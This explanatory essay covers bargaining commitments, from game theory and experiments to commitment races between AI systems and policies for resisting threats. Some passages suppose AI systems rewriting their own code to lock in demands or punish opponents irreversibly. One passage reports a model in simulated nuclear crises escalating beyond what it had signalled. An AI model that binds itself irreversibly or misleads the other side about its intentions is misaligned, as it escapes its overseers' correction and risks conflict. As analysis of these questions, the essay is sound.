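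- If Ben gives way, he gets 0.2 and pays 0.25, a result of −0.05. He would rather have no deal, so he sticks.
- If Ann gives way, she gets 0.55 and pays 0.25, a result of 0.30. She would rather have this than nothing, so she gives way.

Ann demanded so much that Ben had nothing to gain by backing down, which made his own demand credible. With these costs, each side's equilibrium share must lie between one third and two thirds. If Ann's cost is three times as high, her share lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If both costs become very large but stay in a ratio of three to one, the range for Ann's share narrows towards three quarters of the pie.

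In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the two sides can make new demands whenever neither gives way. They agree immediately if they never stay with a plan that both would gain by renegotiating. Without this condition, there are also equilibria in which they begin with extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement.

### Why a small fee can make conflict more likely

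Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that a small fee for each attempt to commit can lead people to make risky commitments more often, because it makes moderate commitments pointless.

Suppose commitments always hold, and Ann and Ben each plan to bind themselves to demanding half. If Ben does, Ann gets half even without binding herself, so she can save the fee. But if Ben expects her to do that, he should bind himself to demanding the whole pie. Moderate commitments are therefore unstable. In the remaining outcomes, either one side takes everything, or both gamble and conflict is very likely.

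If attempts sometimes fail, the outcomes in which one side takes everything disappear as well, because the person who was going to get nothing can now try for the whole pie and hope that the other's attempt fails. In the worked example, *d* is 1, so trying is dominant for any value of *q* below 1, provided the fee is small enough. Both try for everything, and negotiations fail with probability *q*². That is 25 percent of the time if the device works half the time, and 81 percent if it works 90 percent of the time. More reliable commitments therefore make the outcome worse, unless they become so reliable that challenging one is no longer worth the fee.

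In this model, a demand for the whole pie is as likely to hold as a demand for half. Dutta, in work on uncertain commitment, identifies this assumption as the argument's weak point. When people choose whether to give way, and the penalty for doing so varies, a demand for everything gives the other side every reason to hold to its own demand, so nobody demands everything.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, extend this kind of model to groups of three or more. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which all members make extreme demands, each hoping that everyone else's commitment will fail. When commitments are unlikely enough to hold, every equilibrium they consider involves wasteful delay, which gets worse as the group grows. If a deal can go ahead with even one member left out, the delay disappears. The proposer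 leaves out the member who demands most, so members compete to ask for less.

### Imitating stubborn people

In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul described another way to gain from commitment without a commitment device. Some people may be so stubborn that they never accept less than a fixed share. If the other side cannot tell who is stubborn, a reasonable person can make the same demand and hope to pass for a stubborn one.

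Suppose one person in a hundred always insists on 0.6 of the pie, and Ann and Ben, who are both reasonable, each demand 0.6 too. Each waits for the other to give in, while the pie loses 1 percent of its value every day.

1. If Ben gives in today, he gets 0.4. Waiting one more day costs him 1 percent of that, or 0.004.
2. If Ann gives in during that day, he gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more than he would get by conceding.
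3. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that she gives in that day is at least 0.004 / 0.2, or 2 percent.

In equilibrium, each side gives in at this rate, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The longer Ann holds out, the more likely it seems that she is truly stubborn. After about 230 days, every reasonable person would have given in. With these numbers, the first concession takes about 25 days on average, and the delay destroys a fifth of the pie. Each side expects 0.4 of the pie, which is what it would have got by conceding on the first day.

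Unlike the people in Ellingsen and Miettinen's earlier model, Ann and Ben nearly always reach a deal, but they lose part of the gain through delay, as in a long strike. The threat of delay can lose its force if people have alternatives to the deal. According to Dutta's 2011 survey, Compte and Jehiel found that such outside options may cancel the effect of stubborn types.

Delay can also occur without stubborn people. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random times. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and settle when one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

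### Commitments that depend on each other

So far Ann and Ben have bound themselves separately. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of commitment game, in which players first make commitments and then act. In the kind Ludovic Renou studied in 2009, each player can unconditionally give up some of their own actions. This helps when giving up a threatening action makes it safe for others to cooperate, as with a corporation's "right" to be sued.

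Binding yourself does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides are tempted to defect. If Ann gives up the option to defect, Ben gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so he defects and she gets 0.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet studied conditional commitments in 2010. If each player commits to cooperate provided the other makes the matching commitment, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, as it does between programs that read each other's code. The conditions are hard to state because Ann's commitment refers to Ben's, which refers back to hers, and so on.

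Zhu and colleagues avoid this circle with a simpler procedure:

1. Each player proposes an action for themselves.
2. Everyone sees the proposals and decides whether to accept the joint plan.
3. If all accept, the plan binds everyone. If anyone refuses, all are free to act as they like.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players propose to cooperate and both accept. If Ann refuses, they play the ordinary game, where both defect and she gets 1 instead of 2.

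If Ann and Ben used this procedure to divide the pie, they would not bind themselves to 0.9 each, because neither would accept a plan that gave both nothing. But Ann could still refuse every plan that gave her less than 0.7. Conditional commitments can prevent waste, but they do not determine how the pie is divided, and they do not help if one side has bound itself before the procedure starts.

### Commitment in the laboratory

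Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how people use commitments that are certain to hold. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide €12 with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. The basic game was the ultimatum game, except that the proposer still got €2 if the responder rejected the offer.

A third of the student pairs played it in this form. In another third, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In the rest, both players could do so at the same time.

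A self-interested responder who can commit alone should demand €10, leaving the proposer the €2 they would get anyway. No responder did this. The average commitment in the two commitment games was about €6.40, close to an equal split. Proposers in the ultimatum game, who had a similar advantage, were much greedier, and seven of them tried at least once to keep €10 or more. When both players could commit, nearly all had settled on €5 or €6 by the end.

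Even so, by the final round responders earned about €2.30 more when only they could commit than in the ultimatum game, and about €2.40 more when both players could. Proposers earned roughly the same in all three games. Most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed, because agreement was 21 to 26 percentage points more likely with commitments.

These results are more encouraging than the theory, but the experiment left out two of the main causes of conflict. The students' commitments could not fail, so no student could gamble that the other's would, and an equal split was an obvious compromise. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the students' restraint to fairness, particularly a wish to leave the other person a reasonable range of choices.

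In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders chose how much backing down would cost them. Proposers conceded more to responders who chose a cost high enough to keep them from backing down, but many responders chose a lower one. Responders did not change their behavior when they learned that the proposer was already committed, even though this should have warned them of a possible deadlock.

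Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's theory in 2015 by adding players who never changed their demand. Other participants imitated these players, as the theory predicts. But they made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the theory predicts.

### Greece's red lines

Public commitments in real negotiations are often much weaker than those in the laboratory. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* begins with the 2015 talks between Greece, the other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund. The new Greek government had announced several "red lines". On 15 May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras assured the Greek people that there was "no possibility or chance" of backing down on pensions and labour issues. On 5 July, Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum. On 13 July, Tsipras signed a preliminary agreement that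 provided €86 billion but crossed almost all the red lines. It included pension cuts and a looser labour market.

Tsipras had used the method Schelling describes, a public statement that makes concessions embarrassing. The statement made backing down worse, but apparently not worse than having no deal. According to Tatur, most observers had thought all along that Greece was unlikely to stick to its red lines.

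Tatur asks why anyone would make announcements that few people believe. In Tatur's model, each side makes a demand that will probably not bind it, and the two demands are slightly incompatible. Later, each side can insist on its demand or compromise, unless it turns out to be bound. If a side insists, it gains half the gap between the demands when the other compromises, but loses the whole deal when the other is bound. The side whose opponent is more likely to be bound therefore has more reason to compromise.

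When each side has only a very small chance of being stuck with its demand, almost every negotiation ends in a compromise, but the terms still depend on the ratio of the two chances. Suppose one side's chance is 3 percent and the other's is 1 percent. If they are equally good at haggling and neither is averse to risk, the first side gets roughly three quarters of the gain. An announced demand that will almost certainly fail to bind can still improve a side's final terms, provided it is less likely to fail than the other side's.

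Nobody can observe how Greece would have fared without its red lines, so this explanation is hard to test on a single case. Tatur gives wage talks as a more ordinary example. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg in 2015, the union IG Metall demanded a raise of 5.5 percent, the employers offered 2.2 percent, and they settled on 3.4 percent, a little over a third of the way from the offer to the demand. The employers may have been less willing to concede, or the union may have asked for more than it expected to get.

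## What happens when both sides hurry to commit first?

Tsipras could cross his own red lines because announcing them had not removed his option to sign. An AI system that could remove such options might bargain very differently. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents that can bind themselves this way have a reason to do so as early as they can, and that two of them may do it so early that both regret it.

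### Why each side wants to be early

The argument concerns agents that choose only by the consequences they expect from each option. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, so if somebody has deliberately left it with two bad options, it takes the less bad one.

1. An agent of this kind gives in to a commitment it has learned of whenever resisting would cost more. Ben swerves once he sees that Ann has locked her steering wheel.
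2. It also exploits anyone it expects to give in. Ann locks the wheel because she expects Ben to swerve.
3. An agent that binds itself before learning about the other side therefore gets its way, provided the other side learns of the commitment in time.
4. Each agent gains by binding itself early, before it has found out much or thought for long.
5. Agents that bind themselves early know less, so they are more likely to choose badly. Two of them may also bind themselves in ignorance of each other, to demands that clash.

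Kokotajlo compares this race to commit to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass a growing pot of money or stop and keep the larger part. Both do better if they pass for a long time, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would all do better if they all learned more before committing.

Concern for reputation can prevent a race. A child who hands over lunch money to one bully may attract others, so even an agent that cares only about consequences will often resist. Kokotajlo accepts that this concern is enough in most ordinary cases, but thinks the stakes can be too high, or the effect on reputation too small, for it to prevent a race. The argument that agents will race also wouldn't apply to an agent that refused on principle to give in, though such refusals have problems of their own.

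The order of commitments matters in formal models. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which one of three agents tries to coerce the others with a threat. If the third agent can commit before the other two, it can nullify the threat. If it commits last, the threat works, because the third agent knows it would have to carry out any counter-threat it made. But in this model the agents commit in a fixed order and see earlier commitments, so no agent has to commit without knowing whether another already has.

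The rest of Kokotajlo's case relies on argument alone, because nobody has observed AI systems in a race of this kind. The description of a consequentialist fits people poorly, as the modest demands of the students in Jena suggest. Kokotajlo calls the essay's claims strong but "weakly held", and does not say that disaster is likely.

### What counts as first

Who counts as first in a commitment race depends on what each party knew when it chose, and only indirectly on timing. Suppose Ann locks her steering wheel at noon, and Ben, who hasn't heard about it, locks his at one. Neither lock influenced the other driver, so neither driver counts as first, and they crash. Now suppose Ben works out at eleven that Ann will lock her wheel at noon whatever he does, so he decides to swerve. He decides before she acts, but his decision depends on hers, so she counts as first.

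An agent can therefore lose by being too good at prediction, even though prediction is an advantage in many games. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) describes *ampeh*, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap twice and jump onto one foot, one trying to match the other's foot and the other trying to avoid a match. A robot that could predict its opponent would win. Two robots could not both predict each other in time, even if they could read each other's programs, because their feet would have to both match and not match. In Chicken, suppose Ben can simulate Ann perfectly and always makes the best reply to what he finds. If Ann is much simpler and always drives straight, Ben swerves, so she gets 1 and he gets −1.

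Ben could drive blindfolded so that Ann's lock cannot influence him. If she knows about the blindfold, she has less reason to lock her wheel. But if both drivers are blindfolded, each has to guess what the other will do. It may also be hard for an agent to avoid learning about its opponent, because even thinking about the opponent's incentives is a rough way of predicting what it will do.

Reasoning as if one had moved first does not influence the other side. Gibbard considers two drivers heading toward each other. One judges each choice by how well it would turn out if the other driver had foreseen it and made the best reply. Driving straight looks best, because the other driver would swerve, but if both drivers reason this way, they collide.

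Gibbard traces the mistake to confusing two meanings of "if". Suppose someone good at arithmetic will receive prizes of $58 and $67, but only if they mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test. They can reasonably think, "If I am going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer." But they can't conclude that they should mark $130 to get more money, because marking it wouldn't change the total. Likewise, a driver who expects to be understood can think, "If I am going to drive straight, he expects it." It doesn't follow that he *would* expect it, and swerve, if she were to drive straight. FDT agents would use this second claim where the other driver responds to a prediction of their decision procedure, but it doesn't help against a driver who is ignoring them.

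### Becoming updateless as a move in the race

An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early.

Suppose that on Monday Ann thinks there is a 95 percent chance that Ben will learn her policy and yield to it, and a 5 percent chance that he will drive straight regardless. A policy of always driving straight is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to her. If her policy were to swerve whenever he drove straight, he would drive straight and she would lose 1. So she becomes updateless and adopts the policy of always driving straight. But Ben makes the same calculation that day, before either can learn the other's policy. On Tuesday they learn each other's policies, and they crash because neither will change course in response.

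Commitment races might push early AI systems into committing too soon, so Macé and colleagues developed open-minded updatelessness, which lets agents reconsider when they think of a new possibility. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that open-mindedness might prevent merely careless commitments. But open-mindedness does not remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demand, since taking account of the demand means losing bargaining power. So two open-minded agents can both ignore each other's demands. They are then playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and may start with different beliefs about who is likely to yield.

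### Two standards of fairness

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems want to protect themselves from bullies. Each thinks about commitment races for a while, then rewrites itself to resist bullying and punish it heavily. But they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

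The two standards can clash in a small bargaining problem. Suppose Ann and Ben are AI systems that must divide 90 hours on a shared computer, and neither gets any time unless they agree. Each hour is worth 1 to the system that uses it. Ann can use all 90 hours, but Ben can use only 45.

| | How it divides the time | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Makes the product of the two gains as large as possible | 45 | 45 |
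| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Gives each the same fraction of the most they could get | 60 | 30 |

Nash's standard favors the equal split, because 45 × 45 = 2,025 is more than 60 × 30 = 1,800. Kalai and Smorodinsky's favors 60 and 30, which gives each side two thirds of its maximum. Ann can defend the second split by pointing out that she has a use for twice as many hours as Ben. Ben can reply that she could use the last 45 only if he got nothing, so those hours should not affect what counts as a fair compromise.

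If Ann insists on 60 hours and Ben on 45, they are demanding 105 hours when only 90 are available, and each thinks the other is a bully. If they swapped standards of fairness, Ann would ask for 45 and Ben for 30, leaving 15 hours unclaimed. So different ideas of fairness lead to conflict here only if each side holds the one that favours it. That may be the more common case, if agents tend to be convinced by arguments for their own share.

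### Two demands for 60 percent

Agents can also make incompatible commitments even if they don't care about fairness. Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they can see that the other has too. Their successors then demand a total of 120 percent of the resource.

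Hurrying makes it more likely that both systems will act before either can verify the other's lock. Suppose verification takes one day, and a system that verifies the other's lock before acting will settle for 40 percent. If each acts at a random moment within a ten-day period, the chance that they act less than a day apart is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. If both rush and the period shrinks to two days, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent.

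Locking in its demand can still be the better choice for each system, given the information it has. Let *p* be the chance that the other system locks in its demand without seeing what this one does. Suppose the two split the resource equally if neither locks in a demand, and both get nothing if their demands clash.

```
Lock in 60%:   (1 - p) × 0.6
Wait:          p × 0.4 + (1 - p) × 0.5

Locking in is better if  p < 0.2
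```

If each system puts *p* at 10 percent, locking in is worth 0.54 and waiting is worth 0.49, so both lock in and both get nothing. Almost any deal would have been better for both in hindsight (ex post), but each may still have chosen correctly given what it believed beforehand (ex ante). DiGiovanni uses this distinction to explain why conflict can happen even though it harms both sides.

### Would machines race when people seldom do?

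Kokotajlo argues that the relative rarity of threats and costly fights in human society doesn't show that AI systems will avoid them too, because people can't make binding commitments at will. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone very badly if she had been physically able to commit to it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that it was impossible to make that resolution binding.

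A machine might be able to commit itself by altering its code. Kokotajlo adds that machines may find it easier than people do to prove their commitments, and that some will be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, particularly if they doubt that other powerful agents are watching. Human society is not a very reassuring comparison, since people make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

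This reply is plausible for future machines, but "just alter the code" makes binding sound easier than it is. A backup could restore the old code, and others may be unable to verify the change. A system might still commit itself if it wrongly expected others to believe the commitment.

Current language models can reason about commitment. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude did so explicitly in 85 percent of games, Gemini in 71 percent and GPT-5.2 in 62 percent. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time, so an opponent who had learned to trust its signals would have underestimated it. These results show that models can use Schelling's ideas about credibility in a crisis, but they don't show whether a model would hurry to remove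 its own options.

### Is there really any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents have plenty of time to think carefully and commit to a moderate demand. It concerns superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that can deal with each other only by simulation. Each has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning takes too much computation for the other to simulate, but neither deadline is urgent.

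The post also dismisses the very simple agents that win many thought experiments by committing at once. In reality, such an agent would either be too stupid to have anything worth bargaining over or have been built by a more intelligent agent, in which case the bargain would be with its creator.

Careful agents may still misjudge each other slightly, so the post proposes that they punish greedy demands in proportion. Suppose two agents each demand 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 percent, so the 2-point overlap in their demands loses them 6 points in total instead of the whole pie.

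The rule works much worse for larger overlaps. If both demand *d* percent, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent. Demands for 60 percent would leave them with 20 percent each, and demands for two thirds would leave them with nothing. The proposal therefore depends on agents guessing each other's demands quite accurately without looking.

An agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author at first gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, but a few days after publishing the post found a flaw that might be fatal.

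Suppose Ann refuses unfair demands, except from an agent that committed itself to its demand before it could know she would make this exception. By yielding to such an agent, she gets a small share instead of nothing. The exception doesn't seem to encourage unfair demands, because it applies only to agents that could not have known about it, so Ann appears to have a good reason to make it. But if other agents reason as she does, an agent can win by committing itself to a greedy demand before it can know about their exceptions, and agents again have a reason to hurry.

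The author still thinks that proportional punishment could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. Even if the flaw can be fixed, agents do not learn what the other side will demand just by having more time. If they avoid finding out, they could still choose incompatible demands, however long they think. The argument also fits distant simulators better than two AI systems on Earth, where one may be unable to avoid learning of the other's commitment.

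### Would capable agents see the trap?

Another objection is that any AI system intelligent enough to be dangerous would recognise this problem and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise, so their later intelligence may come too late. A related objection is that an agent gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would also accept many other bad arguments, and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

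DiGiovanni argues that skill at other problems may not carry over to bargaining. More capable agents should be better at making and checking the conditional commitments that solve the prisoner's dilemma, where both players want the same improvement. But in Chicken, each driver wants a different outcome, and being able to commit also helps each one insist on their own.

The best way to bargain is also unclear, because it depends on the opponent. An AI system that has mostly dealt with opponents who yield may learn to make bold demands, while one that has met stubborn opponents may learn caution. Both could be highly capable and still expect different things from a new opponent. Even if they accepted the same decision theory, they might model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also face their first high-stakes negotiation well before they reach their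 full capability.

DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, because greedy demands are riskier than fair ones, which more kinds of agents will accept. The reply to the objection therefore shows less than Kokotajlo's most alarming example might suggest. It gives a reason not to assume that intelligence will solve the problem, but no estimate of how often intelligence will fail to solve it.

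### When waiting is costly

Agents could avoid haste by agreeing to postpone all major commitments until they know more, but they could lose opportunities by waiting. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains that some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future. For example, people can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

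Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of using advanced AI to gain control of nearly all future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1, but they could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. Suppose each country values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), which is one-fiftieth of what the deal would give it.

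The opportunity to agree on an equal split disappears as the two sides learn who is ahead. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92 percent, it would rather gamble than accept an equal split. Both sides might regret having waited for more information.

In Forethought's deal, unlike in a race to commit, both parties know the terms when they accept them. They are unsure who would win without a deal, which helps them agree. In a race, the two sides may fail to agree because each is unsure what the other has bound itself to demand. A ban on all early commitments would prevent useful deals as well as dangerous demands.

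Early deals are also risky because the parties may give up something before they understand its value. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests limits on how much anyone can sign away, and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Countries could also agree for a fixed period and then renegotiate, but they might spend that period racing for a stronger bargaining position.

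The deal is also hard to enforce, because a country that became confident of winning would want to break it. Forethought suggests that each side could put AI systems in charge of retaliating against violations. Each side would then have to verify how the other's systems worked, which is the same problem that delays recognition of the 60 percent demands.

A large gain from early agreement can also make a race to commit first more tempting. In the example, each country would accept anything above 100 of the 10,000 units, so both prefer any split between about 1 and 99 percent to no deal. If either could bind itself before the talks began, it could gain a lot by demanding far more than half.

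## Does refusing to give in to threats stop the race?

Committing to a greedy demand helps only if the other side gives in. Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* assumes that agents yield to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave them worse off. If everyone knew that greedy demands would fail, nobody would have a reason to hurry to make one.

Parfit described this remedy in 1984. If people could read each other's dispositions perfectly, someone who became a "threat-fulfiller", carrying out every threat whatever the consequences, could claim the largest share of every joint project or even make slaves of the others. Parfit's answer is to become a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in. A threat-fulfiller who knows this has nothing to gain from making a threat and would lose by carrying it out. Parfit still thought it irrational to ignore a threat that somebody had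 made, as in the case of the coconut and the bomb.

### A gang that predicts its victims

Suppose a ransomware gang can encrypt a company's files and demand $100,000 to restore them. Losing the files would cost the company $1,000,000. An attack costs the gang $20,000 in work and risk of arrest, whether or not the company pays. The gang first predicts whether the company would pay, and attacks only if it expects payment.

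A company that follows CDT pays once the gang has locked its files, because paying is cheaper than losing them, while a company that follows FDT refuses, because the gang's forecast of whether it will pay depends on its policy.

| | Gang predicts correctly | Gang predicts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT company (pays)** | Attack. Company loses $100,000, gang gains $80,000 | No attack. Nobody loses anything |
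| **Refusing company** | No attack. Nobody loses anything | Attack. Company loses $1,000,000, gang loses $20,000 |

If the gang is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of company, the CDT company loses $95,000 on average and the refusing company $50,000. Refusing is the better policy if the gang's accuracy is above about 91 percent. This threshold is high because the files are worth ten times the ransom. If they were worth only twice the ransom, the threshold would be about 67 percent.

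One ransom covers the cost of five attacks, so a gang that can't tell which companies would pay will attack all of them as long as more than one in five would. A lone refuser then gets attacked like everyone else and loses ten times as much as a company that pays. If more than four in five refuse, the attacks stop, and even the companies that would have paid are safe. So refusing protects a company only if gangs can tell that it will refuse, or if most other companies refuse too.

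A gang might also attack a known refuser to make its later threats more believable. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion happens, describes this motive. Its author expects that such attacks usually harm the threatener, but says this is far from clear.

### Accepting a greedy demand just rarely enough

Flat refusal leads to large losses when the other side has already bound itself, or has honestly misjudged what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop FDT, proposed a softer policy in the web novel *planecrash*, where children learn it while dividing sweets. Mikhail Samin explains it in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*.

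Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a pie, and Ben thinks half is fair. If Ann demands more than half, he accepts with a probability slightly below the fair share divided by her demand:

```
Demand of 0.6:   0.5 / 0.6  =  83.3%
Demand of 0.8:   0.5 / 0.8  =  62.5%
```

If Ann demands 0.6, she gets it a little less than five times in six, so she averages just under 0.5. She could have had 0.5 for certain by asking for it. Ben averages about 0.33, whereas flat refusal would get him nothing. In the novel, the children also reduce the probability of accepting a little further for greedier demands, so a person does worse the more they ask for.

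The policy also limits the losses when two people disagree about what is fair. If Ann thinks she deserves 52 percent and Ben thinks she deserves 50, he accepts her demand about 96 percent of the time, and they lose about 4 percent of the pie on average. The two AI systems dividing 90 hours of computer time disagreed by much more. Ann demanded 60 hours, and Ben thought 45 was fair for her. Under this policy, he would accept about 75 percent of the time, and they would lose a quarter of the hours on average instead of deadlocking every time.

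People do something similar in the ultimatum game. *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article, lists how often responders in one study accepted each share of $10. The table compares these rates with Samin's policy and shows what a proposer could expect from the people in the study.

| Offer to the responder | Accepted under the policy (just under) | Accepted by people | Proposer's average from people |
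|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (exactly) | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

A proposer does best by offering these people an equal split, but only by six cents. They also reject very low offers much more often than they need to, which wastes money if the offer was an honest mistake. Responders who scored well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 about 92 percent of the time, so a proposer who offered them $4 could expect $5.52, more than from an equal split.

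How often the policy requires refusal depends on what the threatener stands to lose. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If Ann commits to driving straight, Ben can swerve 97 percent of the time, because the 3 percent risk of a crash reduces her average to 1.85, less than she would get from the coin toss. Ben still loses about 4 on average, instead of the 1 he would lose by always swerving.

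The ransomware gang has much less to lose. Attacks would become unprofitable only if the company paid less than 20 percent of the time, so it would still lose its files in most attacks. If the victim knows nothing about the threatener's costs, Samin recommends never giving in.

### When the other side can make another offer

The arithmetic holds only if a refusal ends the negotiation. One of Samin's readers pointed out that if it doesn't, a proposer could start with a tiny offer, wait for the dice roll, and raise the offer a little after each refusal. The responder would never end up with more than a fair share and would often get less.

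The reader suggested that Ben could refuse every later offer that was less than fair. Samin replied that Ann could still exploit this by demanding nine tenths of the pie, which Ben accepts about half the time, and offering an equal split whenever he refuses. On average she would get (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 of the pie. Samin instead suggested turning down every early offer, bargaining until the other side will go no further, and using the dice only on that final offer.

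This works if Ben can tell which offer is final. But Ann may come back with a better offer for an honest reason, such as having tried her best alternative and found that it went badly. If Ben refuses to reopen the talks, he misses out on a good deal, and if he always reopens them, she can pretend to have learned something new.

### Someone who committed earlier

Samin argues that Ben can ignore whether Ann bound herself before he chose his policy. He can respond to her demand as he would have if she hadn't, and agents who foresee this will not bind themselves.

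DiGiovanni objects that this shows only that threatening Ben is a mistake once Ann knows his policy. She may have bound herself before she knew it, expecting him to use a different one. His policy can't deter her if she didn't foresee it, so they sometimes lose a deal they both wanted because of how the dice fall.

The softer policy is particularly weak here, because it makes greed only slightly unprofitable. Suppose Ann must bind herself to one demand before she knows whom she will meet. Some people will accept anything, and the rest accept a demand for 0.6 with a probability of 82 percent. If she demands 0.6, she gets 0.6 from the first group and an average of 0.492 from the second, which is only 0.008 less than she would get by demanding half. She therefore does better by demanding 0.6 if she thinks more than about 7 percent of people will accept anything.

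If the second group always refused instead, she would demand 0.6 only if she thought more than 83 percent of people would accept anything. Always refusing deters her much more strongly, but when it fails, the whole pie is lost. Ben can choose something in between. If people like him accepted 70 percent of the time, the threshold would be about 44 percent.

Ann can also use Ben's policy against him. Suppose she thinks a fair split is 0.6 for her and 0.4 for him. By the same formula, she should accept his demand for half just under 80 percent of the time, so that he gains nothing by asking for more than 0.4. One of Samin's commenters described this as a symmetry, in which each side wants a policy of ignoring the other's threats or refusals so that the other side will adapt to it. The commenter thought cooperation among targets might break the symmetry, but that other factors might favour the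 threateners.

### A rock with an ultimatum

A "rock" here is a party whose behaviour is fixed regardless of incentives. Suppose Ben has to divide $10 with a rock that has "$9" painted on it, which leaves $1 for him. If he refuses, he loses the $1 and doesn't change what the rock does. But if he accepts, other people have a reason to turn themselves into rocks, or to send one to bargain for them.

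Samin recommends treating the rock like any other player who demands $9 and accepting a little less than 56 percent of the time. Another reader objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. Samin agreed, provided nobody set the boulder rolling to influence the driver. If somebody did, or turned themselves into a boulder because they expected drivers to swerve, Samin thinks the driver should treat it as a threat.

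A commenter in a separate discussion of commitment races argued that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to create the rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock cannot change. The commenter added that hiding the rock's origin works only for a while, because people have reason to suspect every rock once most rocks that turn up in negotiations are disguised bargainers.

Ransomware that spreads by itself is a realistic example. The program attacks whatever it reaches, and refusing to pay cannot change what it does, but the people who wrote it released it because they expected victims to pay. A victim who refuses can influence those who write the next one. Similarly, a manager may write a rule that gives customer service staff no power to grant refunds, so that arguing with them is useless. The customer's real opponent is the manager. One of Samin's readers thought this practice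 was common.

This reply covers only makers who considered how others would respond. If someone creates a rock without considering whether others would refuse to give in, refusing does no more good than refusing to swerve for a natural boulder. DiGiovanni's objection therefore applies to the maker as much as to the rock.

### What counts as a threat

Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. When a speaker says they will do something unless the listener complies, the statement is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of them, and a warning if it would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker. A bank gives a warning when it says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage, and so does a landlord who says he will evict a tenant unless she pays the rent. Both would act for their own benefit even if the announcement influenced no one. A person who refused to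 give in to anything that sounded like a threat, including these warnings, would soon lose their home.

The distinction between extortion and bargaining matters because giving in to extortion encourages others to try it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a successful bargain does not encourage anyone to do harm. But to apply the distinction, people need a baseline, a view of what would have happened if the speaker had not been trying to influence the listener.

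In a wage dispute, each side can choose a baseline that suits it. A union might say that its members will strike unless they get a raise, even though a strike would cost both sides money. This is a threat if the baseline is continued work at the old wage, but if the baseline is that nobody has agreed to work, the workers are only declining an offer. Neither baseline is obviously right, so a firm that refuses to give in to threats could end up in a strike with a union that believes it has made none.

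Samin thinks that locking someone up to prevent further crimes is not a threat, but that smarter people would ignore punishment meant only to deter. A commenter replied that a state has a reason to punish them anyway, as an example to others, so a clever person should still take the law seriously.

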